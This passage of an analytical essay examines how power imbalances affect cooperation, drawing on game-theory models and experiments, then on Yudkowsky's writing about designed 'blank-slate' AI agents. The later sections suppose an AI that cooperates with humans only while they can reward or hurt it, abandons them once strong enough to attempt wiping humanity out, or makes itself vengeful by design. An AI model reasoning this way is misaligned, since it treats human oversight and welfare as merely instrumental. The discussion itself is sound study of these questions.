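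However, the formula assumes that the two parties help equally often, which they don't have to do. If α is 0.65 and the weak neighbour lends something every round while the strong one lends the pump every second round, the strong neighbour averages 0.55 a round and the weak one about 1.48. At *w* = 0.9, both do better to keep to this pattern if whoever breaks it loses all future help. So a strong blank-slate agent might demand better terms where Colnaghi and colleagues' strong party would stop cooperating, because that party can choose only tit-for-tat or constant defection. At α = 1 the weak party has nothing to offer, so no terms would help.

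The parties would still have to settle on terms, and inequality makes this harder. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *How does inequality affect cooperation and coordination?* describes experiments in which unequal players began with mismatched expectations and so took longer to coordinate on the best joint outcome. The players still showed a noticeable preference for fairness. Blank-slate agents have no such preference to guide them towards a particular split.

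Experiments with unequal prisoner's dilemmas broadly fit the model. In the studies that Colnaghi and colleagues review, people cooperated less in unequal games than in equal ones. Players with less to gain from cooperation were more tempted to defect, while those with more to gain were more likely to start cooperating and less likely to retaliate. Showing people the payoffs reduced cooperation in unequal games but increased it in equal ones.

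It is hard to tell from these results how a blank-slate agent would behave. Colnaghi and colleagues suggest that the players with less to gain defected to narrow the gap in payoffs. An agent that doesn't care how its payoff compares with its partner's would not have this reason to defect, though it would still respond to the threshold.

### Strategies that respond to power

If strong parties often do better by defecting, we might expect selection to favour individuals who notice who is stronger. Colnaghi and colleagues tested this in a population whose members met an equal in half of their meetings, someone stronger in a quarter and someone weaker in a quarter. A strategy specified either tit-for-tat or constant defection for each of these three situations, so there were eight possible strategies.

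In the prisoner's dilemma, a strategy can be evolutionarily stable only if it treats stronger and weaker partners alike. If everyone defects when strong, a weak player who cooperates loses *c* and gains nothing, so the weak should defect too. One stable strategy reciprocates with equals and defects on everyone else. But in finite populations, this strategy beat the others only in a narrow range of *w*, and only when the population was large. Otherwise selection favoured defecting on everyone when *w* was low and reciprocating with everyone when *w* was high.

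I don't think this shows that a rational agent should ignore power. With *b* = 1, *c* = 0.4, α = 0.5 and *w* = 0.6, cooperation can last between equals, who need a *w* of at least 0.4, but not between unequals, because the strong party needs at least 0.8. An agent that knows this should reciprocate with equals, provided enough of them reciprocate, and defect against everyone else. Selection probably favours that strategy so rarely because it has to spread from a few individuals surrounded by defectors. An agent choosing its own strategy doesn't need that strategy to spread, but it does need partners who reciprocate.

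Colnaghi and colleagues got a different result in the snowdrift game. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and the road opens for both if at least one of them shovels. Clearing it costs 2*c* in total, which they split if both shovel and which one driver pays if the other stays in the car. In the unequal version, the strong driver again gets the smaller benefit, (1 − α)*b*, and the weak one gets (1 + α)*b*. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.4, and α = 0.5 for the unequal pair, each driver's payoffs are:

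| | Either of two equals | Strong driver | Weak driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shovel | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Only this driver shovels | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Only the other driver shovels | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Neither shovels | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in the prisoner's dilemma, each driver wants the other to do the work. But the weak driver would rather shovel alone and get 0.7 than stay stuck and get 0, while the strong driver would rather stay stuck than shovel alone.

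This means a strategy can exploit the weak and still be stable. The strategy reciprocates with equals and stronger partners, and defects on weaker ones. If everyone follows it, a weak driver shovels in the first round and gets 0.7 even though the strong driver stays in the car. The strong driver gets 0.5 at once, which beats 0.1 a round unless *w* is above 0.8. Equals can keep cooperating if *w* is above 0.4, so with these payoffs the strategy is stable when *w* is between 0.4 and 0.8. In finite populations, selection favoured it at low to intermediate values of *w*, while reciprocating with everyone did better at higher values. Average cooperation fell as α rose in both games.

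Colnaghi and colleagues leave unconditional cooperation out of their main analysis, arguing that if tit-for-tat can't displace constant defection, no other cooperative strategy can. That is reasonable for the prisoner's dilemma, but the omission matters more in the snowdrift game. A weak driver who plays tit-for-tat against a strong defector shovels once and then stops, so both are stuck in every later round. A weak driver who always shovels gets 0.7 each round, which comes to about 2.3 in total if *w* is 0.7, compared with 0.7 for tit-for-tat.

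So a weak blank-slate agent may have good reason to cooperate with someone who never cooperates. Its cooperation is still conditional, because if the other driver always shovelled, the agent would do better to stay in the car and get 1.5. Its best replies are nearly the reverse of reciprocity, since it helps a partner who always refuses and exploits one who always cooperates.

### Unequal costs and unequal punishment

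In this model, power means only the ability to give a larger benefit, and both parties give up the same amount when they help. If those amounts also differ, inequality can make cooperation easier. In *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues studied repeated games in which players receive an endowment each round and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply each player's contribution by that player's productivity and divide the total equally among the players. They compared five ways of assigning endowments and productivities to two players.

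Suppose one player has an endowment of 75 and a productivity of 1.9, while the other has 25 and 1.3. If the first player contributes everything, the pot grows by 142.5 and each player gets half, or 71.25. The first player loses only 3.75 by contributing, and the second gains 71.25. If the second player contributes everything, it loses 8.75 and the first gains 16.25. The first player is much more powerful in Colnaghi and colleagues' sense, but it is giving up 3.75 to keep a partner who gives it 16.25, so it should cooperate whenever *w* is at least 0.23.

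The same calculation for the player with the weaker reason to cooperate gives the threshold in each treatment:

| Treatment | First player's endowment and productivity | Second player's endowment and productivity | Lowest *w* for full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 1.6 | 50, 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Unequal endowments | 75, 1.6 | 25, 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivities | 50, 1.9 | 50, 1.3 | 0.37 |
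| More to the productive player | 75, 1.9 | 25, 1.3 | 0.23 |
| More to the unproductive player | 25, 1.9 | 75, 1.3 | None |

Unequal endowments make cooperation much harder when players are equally productive. But when productivities differ, giving the more productive player a larger endowment lowers the threshold for cooperation from 0.37 to 0.23. The threshold is lowest when that player gets about 69% of the total. A much larger share makes cooperation harder again, and Hauser and colleagues prove that cooperation is never feasible when one player has nearly everything.

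They also ran the five treatments as an online experiment, with about 40 pairs in each. Pairs generated the largest surplus when the productive player had the larger endowment. When the unproductive player had the larger endowment, cooperation quickly broke down. The surpluses differed partly because full contributions would produce 75 in the first case and only 45 in the second. But people also contributed a much larger share of their endowments in the first case, as we would expect from the thresholds.

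A strong party may also cooperate to avoid punishment. Suppose *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and α = 0.8, so the weak party's help is worth only 0.6 to the strong one. If the weak party can also destroy 1 unit of the strong party's payoff after each defection, cooperating now leaves the strong party 1.6 better off in the next round. The strong party should then cooperate when *w* is above about 0.63, unless it can leave. In Hume's terms, the strong party now feels the effects of the weak party's resentment. The threat works only if the strong party expects the weak party to carry it out. It might doubt this if punishing would greatly reduce the weak party's own payoff and the weak party has no desire for revenge.

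Experiments on unequal punishment give mixed results. Colnaghi and colleagues cite a study by Bone and colleagues in which players could choose how much to invest, and differences in how effectively they could punish increased cooperation. Nikiforakis and colleagues found no such benefit in a standard prisoner's dilemma. Work by Kopelman suggests that a stronger punisher helps more when it uses its power to encourage joint cooperation than to exploit its partner. A strong blank-slate agent would use that power in whichever way served its goal better.

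### Help for those who can never repay

Other people can also give the strong a reason to help someone who has no power over them. Sugden describes how, before the welfare state, some British workers took up a collection for any workmate who was sick. In his model, one randomly chosen member of the group falls sick each period, and each of the others decides whether to contribute. Under the rule, members contribute only to someone in good standing. Anyone who refuses to make a required contribution loses that standing until they next make one.

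The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf added members who can fall sick but can never contribute. Sugden shows that the practice can include them if everyone treats them as always in good standing. Suppose a group of ten has one such member, and a contribution costs 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient. A worker who refuses to help this member saves 1, but has a one in ten chance of being the next to fall sick and would then lose contributions worth 24. With *w* at 0.9, the expected loss is at least 2.16, so a blank-slate agent in this group should contribute. The other workers provide the rewards and punishments, which the permanently dependent member can't.

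It is less clear why such agents would adopt this rule. In the example, each of the nine contributors gains 1.5 per period on average under the inclusive rule, but would gain 1.6 under a rule that left the tenth member out. Eriksson makes the same objection to Vanderschraaf's own model, in which people take turns producing goods and are sometimes unable to do anything. Everyone gains from sharing with the temporarily helpless, because everyone will be helpless at some point. But once people can identify who will always be helpless, they no longer have a self-interested reason to include those people.

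Sugden answers that people include them out of humanity, or because a rule about helping the sick easily extends to sick people who can't contribute. Once the rule exists, self-interest is enough to sustain it. Blank-slate agents founding a group on their own would have no sense of humanity, and would probably choose the rule with the payoff of 1.6. A single blank-slate agent that joined a group of humans with the inclusive rule would follow it like everyone else, for as long as the others enforced it.

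## Human generosity toward people who cannot retaliate

The humans in such a group contribute partly because they would lose the others' help if they refused. Experimenters can remove that consequence by having strangers play once, for money, without learning one another's names. A blank-slate agent that wanted the money would give none of it away under those conditions, but many people give some away, though how much usually depends on what the others do.

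### Matching what others give

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 Zurich students into groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project, and every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. Contributing a token therefore cost the contributor 0.6 tokens and gave the other three a total of 1.2. This is a public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players, in which someone who cares only about their own earnings contributes nothing.

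Each student chose an ordinary contribution without knowing what the other three would give. Each also filled in a table with the amount they would contribute for every average the other three might give, from 0 to 20. A die roll then picked one member of each group. That member gave the amount in their table, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions. Any row of the table could therefore cost the student real money. The students knew they would play only once.

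A student's table takes effect only after the other three have chosen, so they can't respond. Suppose all three have put in 20 tokens. A student who contributes nothing earns 44, and one who matches them earns 32. Matching costs the student 12 tokens and raises each of the others' earnings from 24 to 32. The table therefore measures whether people respond to good conduct when those who behaved well can't reward or punish them.

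Half of the students, 22, gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen wrote zero in every row. Only one wrote the same positive number, 1, in every row. The conditional cooperators tended to give slightly less than the others. Four of them matched the others exactly, and only about 12% of all their entries were higher than what the others gave. Fischbacher and colleagues think this shortfall explains why contributions usually fall when groups play repeatedly. If everyone gives 90% of what the others gave last time, contributions halve in about seven rounds, even though nobody has decided to stop cooperating.

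Another six students roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, report that about 10% of participants across samples follow this hump-shaped pattern, which also appeared in a field study of Ethiopian forest users. They simulated how it evolves alongside conditional cooperation, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection, in groups whose project produced little until contributions approached half the maximum. In one set of runs, conditional cooperators made up about 96% of the population when groups had four members. With 12 members, about 56% followed the hump-shaped pattern and 23% were unconditional cooperators. With 16, defectors were the most common type and cooperation fell to about 5%.

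Unconditional cooperators, surprisingly, survive among people who exploit them. When the project produces nothing below the halfway mark, a group of only hump-shaped players never gets past it, but adding one unconditional cooperator always gets the group past. With 12 members and a return of 0.4, full output gives each member 4.8 times the value of a full contribution, including the member who made that contribution. A blank-slate agent in such a group would have reason to contribute everything, even though the others would then cut back. It would lose this reason if the group could reach the mark without its contribution.

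The Zurich results have held up fairly well. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and applied the same definitions to all of them. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free riding was frequent, and unconditional cooperation above the minimum was very rare. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives their shares as 61.3% conditional cooperators and 19.2% free riders.

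People respond to one another in repeated games too. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, had 2,591 Honduran villagers play ten rounds in fixed groups of five. Contributions soon split into a high path and a low one, which rarely converged. Groups in which about 60% of members gave more than average in the first few rounds were very likely to finish on the high path. When the others' contributions rose in one round, a villager's own rose almost one for one in the next. But members of a fixed group can influence each other's later contributions, so a self-interested villager might have responded the same way. By contrast, *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) found no significant difference in cooperation between subjects whose sample of others' choices showed full, partial or no cooperation.

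A more serious doubt is whether people understand the game. Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016) had people play a public goods game with computers, which gain nothing from anyone's generosity. The players still divided into the same types, including conditional cooperators. All 44 Zurich students had answered ten control questions correctly, but Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that correct answers don't guarantee understanding. So some of the matching in these experiments is probably a mistake or a habit of going along with others.

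### Offers with and without a veto

The dictator game is harder to misunderstand, because the dictator keeps whatever the recipient doesn't get. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) used it in *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments* to find out why people make generous offers in the ultimatum game. If proposers care only about fairness, taking away the recipient's veto should not change their offers.

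Forsythe and colleagues put proposers and recipients in separate rooms and paired them at random. Recipients could veto the offer in the ultimatum game but not in the dictator game. With ten dollars at stake, most ultimatum proposers offered half or close to it, while dictators gave a little under a quarter on average. About a fifth of dictators gave nothing, and about a fifth gave half. Dictators gave more when the money was hypothetical than when it was real, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how generous they would be.

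Self-interest can explain much of what proposers do in the ultimatum game. According to Colin Camerer's survey *Behavioral Game Theory* (2003), people refuse offers below about a fifth of the sum roughly half the time, but seldom refuse 40% or more. A proposer who offers two dollars out of ten therefore keeps eight about half the time, for an average of four, while one who offers four dollars nearly always keeps six. A blank-slate proposer who knew this would make fairly generous offers to humans, but would offer another blank-slate agent the smallest amount the rules allow, since that agent would prefer anything to nothing.

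The dictators' gifts have no such explanation. *Dictator Games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred papers and found that dictators gave away about 28% of the sum on average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything. They gave more to recipients who seemed deserving, such as charities or people in need. The dictator gains nothing within the game by giving, so a blank-slate dictator indifferent to the recipient would give nothing, as about 36% did.

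### Taking, anonymity and degrees of power

Some of the giving depends on how the experimenter sets up the choice. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave both players five dollars and the dictator another five to share or keep. About 71% of dictators gave something. When they could also take one dollar from the recipient, only about 35% gave anything, and when they could take all five, about 10% did. If people gave only because they wanted the recipient to have more, adding an option to take money wouldn't stop them from giving. Apparently many give because keeping everything looks like the meanest thing they could do, and it looks fairly decent once they can take money.

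But fewer than half of the dictators who could take all five dollars did so. Leaving a dollar with a powerless stranger costs a dictator as much as giving one, so counting only gifts understates how considerate people were. A blank-slate dictator that wanted money would have taken everything it could in both taking treatments.

People also give less when no one can see what they give. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1994), in *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, ran a dictator game in which not even the experimenter could tell who gave what. Most dictators got an envelope holding ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of the same size. In private, they removed any ten items and sealed the rest for the recipient. Nearly two thirds left no money. The remaining third or so gave something, although they had no reputation to protect.

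These experiments remove all of the recipient's power, but experimenters can also reduce it by degrees. In Ramzi Suleiman's variant of the ultimatum game, a refusal multiplies both players' shares by a number δ between 0 and 1. When δ is 0, a refusal leaves both players with nothing, as in the ordinary ultimatum game. A refusal changes nothing when δ is 1, so the proposer is in effect a dictator. If the proposer offers three dollars out of ten and δ is 0.9, a refusal costs the proposer 70 cents and the recipient 30, so the recipient has only a little power.

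In *Less Power or Powerless?*, Handgraaf, Van Dijk and colleagues (2008) shifted power towards the proposer in this game. Offers fell as the recipient's power shrank, but rose again when the recipient had none. The researchers found that complete powerlessness made proposers feel responsible for the recipient, whereas they still saw a recipient with a weak threat as an opponent to bargain with. Recipients didn't foresee this, and preferred a little power to none.

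A blank-slate proposer would have less reason to offer anything as refusals did less damage, and it would offer nothing once they did none. The strong party in the last section likewise stops cooperating when the weak party's help is worth too little. Human proposers also respond to power, but something else stops their offers from falling to zero.

### Strong reciprocity and uncertain encounters

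One proposal is that humans have a taste for reciprocity itself. Herbert Gintis (2000) used the term strong reciprocity for a tendency to cooperate with others and punish those who don't, even at a personal loss and when repayment is unlikely. Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, had 240 students play public goods games in groups that changed every round, so that nobody met the same person twice. After each round, members could pay one unit to take three from another member, and about 84% did so at least once. Contributions rose over the rounds when punishment was possible and fell when it wasn't, although the punishers could not benefit from the later contributions of the free riders they had punished.

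Strong reciprocity explains the Zurich tables and the refusal of low ultimatum offers well. It explains dictator giving less well, because the recipient has done nothing for the dictator to reciprocate. The origin of strong reciprocity is also disputed, because punishing others puts a strong reciprocator at a disadvantage to neighbours who never punish. Gintis argues that groups with more strong reciprocators were more likely to survive wars and famines. This explanation can work only if reciprocators are concentrated in some groups, as in Skyrms's example of cooperators who mostly meet one another.

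A different explanation doesn't depend on any advantage to the group. In the simulations by Delton and colleagues described earlier, organisms that couldn't be sure a meeting was the last evolved to cooperate too readily. People in a laboratory may have the same tendency. The experimenter tells them they'll never meet their partner again, but for most of human history nobody could have given that assurance. This would also help explain why dictators give less when nobody can trace their choices, since anonymity removes cues that the encounter might have consequences.

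Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-Shot Reciprocity under Error Management Is Unbiased and Fragile*, question how much of this generosity requires a special bias. When they specify what the organisms know and how they decide, selection leads to the choices an unbiased rational agent would make with the same information. If they are right, the model describes sensible caution, which an agent without evolved motives could share. But the model then explains less about why people are generous when they accept that they won't meet again. The cooperation it predicts is also fragile, because it depends on having enough partners who are willing to reciprocate.

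### Cooperating without looking

Generosity can also benefit the giver through its effect on observers. People often trust a friend who helps at once more than one who first asks how long it will take. *Cooperate without Looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) presents a model in which this preference makes sense for both people.

In each round, player 1 receives a sealed envelope that holds the temptation to defect, which is usually low but occasionally high. Player 1 may look inside before choosing to cooperate or defect. Player 2 sees whether player 1 looked and what player 1 chose, then decides whether to end the relationship. If it continues, another round follows with probability *w*.

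Cooperating gives player 1 a payoff of *a*. Defecting gives *c*<sub>L</sub> when the temptation is low, which happens with probability *p*, and *c*<sub>H</sub> when it is high. Both are more than *a*. Suppose player 2 leaves as soon as player 1 looks or defects. Player 1 then has to compare the value of the whole relationship with the average temptation, so cooperating without looking is worthwhile if

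*a* / (1 − *w*) ≥ *p* *c*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − *p*) *c*<sub>H</sub>.

If *a* = 2 and *w* = 0.9, the relationship is worth 20. The temptation is 3 in 95% of rounds and 100 in the rest, so it averages 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 100 = 7.85. Since 20 is greater than 7.85, player 1 should cooperate without looking. A player 1 who looked would find it hard to cooperate when the temptation was 100, because that is more than the relationship is worth.

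Player 2 has reason to care whether player 1 looks if defection on those rare days does enough harm. Suppose player 2 gains 2 from each act of cooperation and loses 50 from a defection. A partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low is then worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6 a round, so player 2 would rather leave. If high-temptation days made up less than about 4% of rounds, player 2 would stay with such a partner, and player 1 could look without losing the relationship. If they made up more than about 17.5%, the average temptation would exceed 20 and player 1 would do better to defect. Not looking is worthwhile only between these two figures.

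A blank-slate agent could play this equilibrium, since the argument for it is simple arithmetic. The agent only needs a partner who can see whether it looked and who is free to leave. It would then behave like a person of principle for as long as doing so gave it the higher expected payoff. It would cooperate no matter how much it stood to lose that day, but only while the partner could end the relationship.

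The model needs an extension to explain kindness to the powerless, because its envelope shows how much the helper would give up but not whether the recipient can repay it. Someone who lends the pump without first asking whether the neighbour is leaving may still reassure other people, who want friends who won't abandon them if they fall ill or lose their money. But in the experiment by Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, about a third of the dictators gave money even though nobody could see what they put in their envelopes. Someone who avoided calculating only when doing so benefited them would have kept the ten dollars. The dictators who gave seem to have had a settled motive that kept working without an audience.

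### Selection for motives

Selection may have equipped people with such motives because animals can't inherit a correct move for every situation. Much of what they do comes from learning, which depends on what they find rewarding. *Learning to cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2016) models how these rewards evolve. Its simulated animals play a repeated donation game, and the payoffs determine how many offspring each has. Each animal inherits four numbers, one for how good or bad each possible outcome of a round feels, and it learns from those feelings rather than directly from the payoffs.

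After each round, the animal adds the feeling, scaled by a learning rate that shrinks over time, to a running score for the action it took. It then usually picks the action with the higher score. Suppose the partner is cooperating, and mutual cooperation feels like 2 while exploiting a cooperator feels like 3, as in the material payoffs. Before scaling, an animal that cooperates nine times in ten adds an average of 1.8 per round to the score for cooperating and 0.3 to the score for defecting. The habit of cooperating persists even though defecting feels better each time than cooperating does. A pair can settle on an outcome only if both animals find it rewarding, so an animal that hates being exploited won't go on cooperating with a defector.

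Dridi and Akçay first compared a few types of animal. One that enjoyed cooperating whatever its partner did lost ground to every other type when the two competed alone. A selfish type that enjoyed only defecting lost ground to a "realistic" type, which liked outcomes with positive material payoffs and disliked those with negative ones. The realistic animals learned to defect against selfish ones and could learn to cooperate with each other. A learner whose rewards are its material payoffs is a special case of the realistic type, so a simple learner without any social motive can end up cooperating conditionally. But it does so out of habit, and two such learners can also settle into mutual defection.

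When Dridi and Akçay let all four feelings evolve freely, the population moved among many types. Across the four ratios of *b* to *c* they report in detail, mutual cooperation felt good 56% to 59% of the time, while being exploited felt good only 11% to 28% of the time. Selfish types were also common, making up the population roughly 15% to 20% of the time. Each pair played 150 rounds in these runs. When pairs played only ten, selfish types were the most common at every ratio, because the more cooperative learners took too long to stop cooperating with them.

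Rewards for mutual cooperation fit the behaviour of conditional cooperators better than that of dictators, whose recipients have no chance to cooperate. Another set of simulations, in which an animal's feelings depended on its own payoff and its partner's, comes closer to dictator giving. When *b* was small compared with *c*, animals tended to evolve a dislike of their partner's success, but when *b* was large enough, they evolved a concern for the product of the two payoffs. For a fixed sum, the product is largest when the shares are equal, so a dictator with enough of this concern would give something away even if the recipient could do nothing in return. In the simulations, this concern mostly led to more rounds in which only one animal cooperated, and it didn't make mutual cooperation more common.

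A motive can also benefit its holder with less sacrifice if others know about it. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, use a game in which each player chooses how much to put into an activity. A player who puts in *x* while the other puts in *y* gets *x*(κ*y* + 1 − *x*), where κ measures how much the players' inputs help or hurt each other. With κ at 0.5, two selfish players each put in 0.67 and get 0.444. Two players who value the other's payoff a third as much as their own each put in 0.75 and get 0.469.

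A single altruist among selfish players also does slightly better than they do. It gets 0.446 from a selfish partner, while two selfish players get 0.444 from each other, because the partner knows the altruist will put in more and responds by putting in more itself. Earlier work on this game allowed only players who best-respond to each other's known preferences. It found that the stable weight on the other's payoff was κ/(2 − κ), which is one third when κ is 0.5. When κ is −0.5, meaning each player's input hurts the other, the weight is −0.2, so selection favours mild spite.

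DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that this result depends on leaving out simpler players who always put in the same amount. Such a player ignores its partner's preferences, so a partner can't influence it by being known to care. If thinking about the partner carries any penalty, the stable strategy in a single game is a fixed input of 0.67, with no altruism. But a player who meets several different games needs a fixed input for each, while one that works out its best move needs only a single weight on the other's payoff. In their simulations of two games, populations usually settled on a single weight when the penalty for each extra number a strategy used was large enough.

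The weight depended on the mix of games. It was positive when half the games had κ at 0.5 and half had it at −0.5. When one game had weak benefits and the other strong harms, even a small share of the harmful game produced spite. When the two games were nearly alike, one fixed input was enough. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty per number may look unrealistically large compared with the penalty for working out a best move, but they argue that learning a separate rule for every situation could be that demanding.

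The simulations include no dictator games, but a motive that helps in many dealings could plausibly also operate in a few where it doesn't. Selection would remove it from those few only if the benefit of telling them apart outweighed the drawbacks. An agent that can easily check who is able to respond has much less use for a general liking for others, and it would have no such motive to act on when it met someone who can't respond.

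## A designed mind with no evolved motives

An agent with no general liking for others seems bad for people who can't respond to how it treats them. With no evolutionary history, it would also lack the human motives that hurt the powerless, such as a wish to dominate. Yudkowsky (2001) argued this second point at length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a work on how to build an artificial intelligence (AI) that would reliably help people. He thought many predictions about AI went wrong by assuming that any mind would have human instincts.

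### Retaliation without the instinct

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that somebody punches in the nose. A human would feel an urge to hit back before having time to think. An inexperienced AI might notice only that a fist had hit it, and decide to stand somewhere else next time. If it knew a little more about people, it would realise that the attacker would follow it, so it might try to change the attacker's mind. Yudkowsky imagines it politely asking the attacker to stop wanting it to be punched. Hitting back isn't an obvious solution, because its immediate effect is only to injure a person, which the AI has no reason to want.

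To arrive at the idea of retaliating, the AI would first have to work out that the attacker meant to harm it. It would also have to understand that two parties can be opposed like chess players, each wanting to block whatever the other wants, and that people are less likely to hit someone who might hit back.

Even then, the AI would have to check that hitting back would do it more good than harm. Suppose a punch sets the AI back 5 units, while hitting back uses up 1 unit and lowers the chance of a second punch from 50% to 20%. Hitting back is then worthwhile, because it saves 1.5 units on average, more than the 1 unit it uses. It would be pointless if the attacker were about to leave the country, and a mistake if bystanders would turn on a machine that hit a human, as Yudkowsky thought they probably would. He suggested that one of the programmers could punch the attacker instead, which would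 deter attackers just as well.

A blank-slate agent might retaliate, but retaliation would be "just another subgoal", as Yudkowsky puts it. He also considers whether the AI would make retaliation a reflex. Humans have the reflex because evolution could build it in small steps, long before any animal could follow the argument for it. Humans also think too slowly to work through the argument during a fight. The connections in a brain work at about 200 steps a second, while the processors Yudkowsky had in mind ran at two billion. An AI could repeat the whole argument each time with almost no delay, whereas a reflex would make it retaliate even when that didn't serve its goal.

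There is at least one exception, which Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, credits to Carl Shulman. An agent may benefit from adding to its goals a desire for retribution strong enough that it would retaliate even at a loss, and then showing others that it has made this change.

For example, suppose an attack takes 5 units from the agent and gives the attacker 2, and the two will never meet again. Retaliating would take another 1 from the agent and 4 from the attacker. An agent that decides case by case won't retaliate, and an attacker who knows this will attack. If the agent has given itself a desire for revenge worth 2 units, it will retaliate, and the attacker can expect to lose 2 units overall. Each attack that still happens now takes 6 units from the agent instead of 5, so the desire serves the agent's original goal if it deters more than one attacker in six. The threat is believable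 because the agent will retaliate even when retaliating no longer serves that goal, which is the same rigidity that makes a reflex wasteful. A designed agent could therefore end up about as vengeful as a human, but only because it had worked out that vengefulness was useful.

### Alliances between approximate equals

Yudkowsky treats friendship in much the same way, arguing that an AI has a reason to stay on good terms with others as long as they have something it wants or can hurt it. He expects any sufficiently intelligent agent to discover this, whether it wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake or exterminate humanity. This fits the results for repeated games between equals, where an agent with almost any goal has reason to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player.

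The agent doesn't have to be selfish for this to work. Yudkowsky thinks selection adds selfishness to a mind, and that a mind can be complete without it. He describes an AI that controls a city's traffic and needs a certain amount of memory. If someone who hates technology pulls out a gigabyte, the AI has a problem to fix, but it doesn't feel wronged. An unselfish AI isn't necessarily safe, however. Yudkowsky warns that an AI that cared only about traffic might run over pedestrians to increase speeds, because its goal gives it no reason not to.

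Human friends often stay loyal when the friendship brings them nothing. Yudkowsky suggested that selection favoured this because a friend who is no use today may be useful later, and because people prefer allies who won't desert them. An AI's alliances would last only as long as they were useful to it. He expected this to keep AIs cooperative while they were close to humans in ability and took part in human commerce, but not once they had the means to try to wipe humanity out. For friendship to last beyond that point, programmers would have to build it in, or the AIs would have to go through their own evolution.

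A blank-slate agent feels no gratitude, so past good treatment gives it no reason to cooperate unless future good treatment depends on what it does now. This is a problem for people who hope that AIs will treat us well if we treat them well. Programmers could try to give an AI the goal of being kind to humans forever if humans were kind to it while it was weak. Yudkowsky saw no reason why this would be easier to build than a goal of being kind to humans whatever they did, and he thought it riskier, because an AI that saw itself as returning a favour might give humanity 1% of the galaxy and keep the rest.

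### Corruption by power as an adaptation

An agent that cooperates while it is weak and stops when it becomes strong looks a lot like a human corrupted by power. Yudkowsky thinks humans have a special tendency toward such corruption that a designed mind would lack.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* explains part of this tendency with a story about four people who want to be chief of a tribe. The first admits to wanting the perks and gets no support. The second wants to serve the tribe but expects to do only about as well as anyone else, and says so, which wins little support. The third also wants to serve the tribe, and sincerely but wrongly expects to do far better than the others. The fourth wants the perks and lies about it, but people are good at spotting liars. The third is the most likely to win, so selection favours people who honestly overrate themselves.

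In two essays from October 2008, Yudkowsky described what happens next. A young rebel sincerely believes that the old leaders are corrupt and that the tribe would be better off without them. Once he is in charge, he finds that he enjoys power. He takes several wives and gives his children more of the meat, so he leaves more descendants than his rivals, although he never planned any of this. The second essay, *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (Yudkowsky, 2008), applies the story to AI. The argument is roughly:

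1. People exploit power when they get it because their ancestors who did so left more descendants, and selection built circuits in the brain for this.
2. Complicated mental machinery of this kind doesn't appear in a mind unless selection or a designer puts it there.
3. A well-designed AI has no such ancestors, and its designers wouldn't add the machinery.
4. So power wouldn't corrupt a well-designed AI.

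Yudkowsky says an AI has essentially no chance of developing this tendency by itself. He also thinks humans need a rule against seizing power even when it seems best for everyone, because the same adaptation distorts their sense of what is best. An AI that could estimate the consequences accurately wouldn't need the rule.

Many readers doubted the first premise. Phil Goetz objected that Yudkowsky had asserted the evolutionary story without showing that it was true, and had never said what he meant by corruption. Yudkowsky had partly conceded the first point. He had told readers they could call his account a just-so story and admitted that hunter-gatherer bands are more egalitarian than it suggests. As evidence, he described feeling a rush of pleasure when he realised that he could publish an equally one-sided account of a reporter who had written an unfair article about him. That experience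 hardly shows that selection built a circuit for abusing power.

Powerful people may behave badly for other reasons. Ruthless people may be better at getting power, or people may not change at all when they get it. Stuart Armstrong commented that a builder who does favours for his friends is a good friend, while a politician who does the same is corrupt. Another reader thought the story fitted Hitler and Stalin poorly, since they used their power mainly to get more of it and took few of the luxuries available to them.

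These alternatives would apply to AIs too. If ruthlessness helps an agent get power, the AIs that win a competition for power will tend to be ruthless. And if corruption is ordinary favouritism with larger consequences, any agent that favours some parties over others could become corrupt.

Goetz then asked whether AIs might face situations where corruption was the best strategy according to game theory. Another commenter replied that an AI wouldn't need to develop a corrupt character the way humans supposedly did. It could work out that a behaviour was useful, adopt it, and drop it when it stopped being useful. Goetz answered that the problem was the same whether the behaviour came from many mutations or a millisecond of reasoning, and the other commenter agreed.

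Goetz seems right about this. If the strong neighbour in the earlier pump example grew stronger, it would help others while it needed them and then stop, even though its goal hadn't changed.

Yudkowsky's argument still rules out some of what people mean by corruption. Power wouldn't change a blank-slate agent's goal, and the agent wouldn't enjoy having others at its mercy. It would give up power that didn't serve its goal, and would start cooperating again as soon as others could make that worthwhile. A human tyrant might refuse to do either, even against his own interests.

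### The same argument about kindness

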